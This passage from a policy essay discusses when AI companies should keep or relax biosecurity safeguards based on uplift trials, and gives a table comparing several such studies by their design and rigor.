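A company can add protections first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, and then use a trial to decide whether to keep them. Righetti recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that anyone needs them, because safeguards take months to develop and get better with use. Suppose a company promised to relax its protections only if a trial could rule out that AI doubles novices' chance of success. The Active Site trial would not have met that condition, because its results were compatible with AI making novices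 up to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants fewer protections. But a company could easily leave precautionary filters in place for years without finding out whether the inconvenience to biologists was necessary. To prevent this, it should set the date of the next trial at the same time as it adds the protections.

### How the main studies compare

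In the table below, "on paper" means participants wrote plans or worked at a computer, or the model answered questions alone. For thresholds, "partly" means the researchers set a standard or registered an outcome without tying it to an action. For outside access, "yes" means a group independent of the model's developer ran the study, and "partly" means the developer published an account of it. The table has no column for skill with the models because none of the studies shows that its participants got as much out of a model as a determined attacker might.

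| Study | Named attacker | Fitting baseline | Hardest steps | Enough people | Threshold and action | Outside access | Route to real danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's planning trial (2024) | Partly | Yes | On paper | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial (2024) | Partly | Yes | On paper | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Benchmarks in three 2025 safety reports, as assessed by Reed and colleagues | Partly | Partly | On paper | Not applicable | Partly | Partly | No |
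| Anthropic's Opus 4.5 planning trial | Partly | Yes | On paper | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly | Yes | On paper | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Yes | On paper | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Partly | Partly | On paper | No | No | Partly | No |
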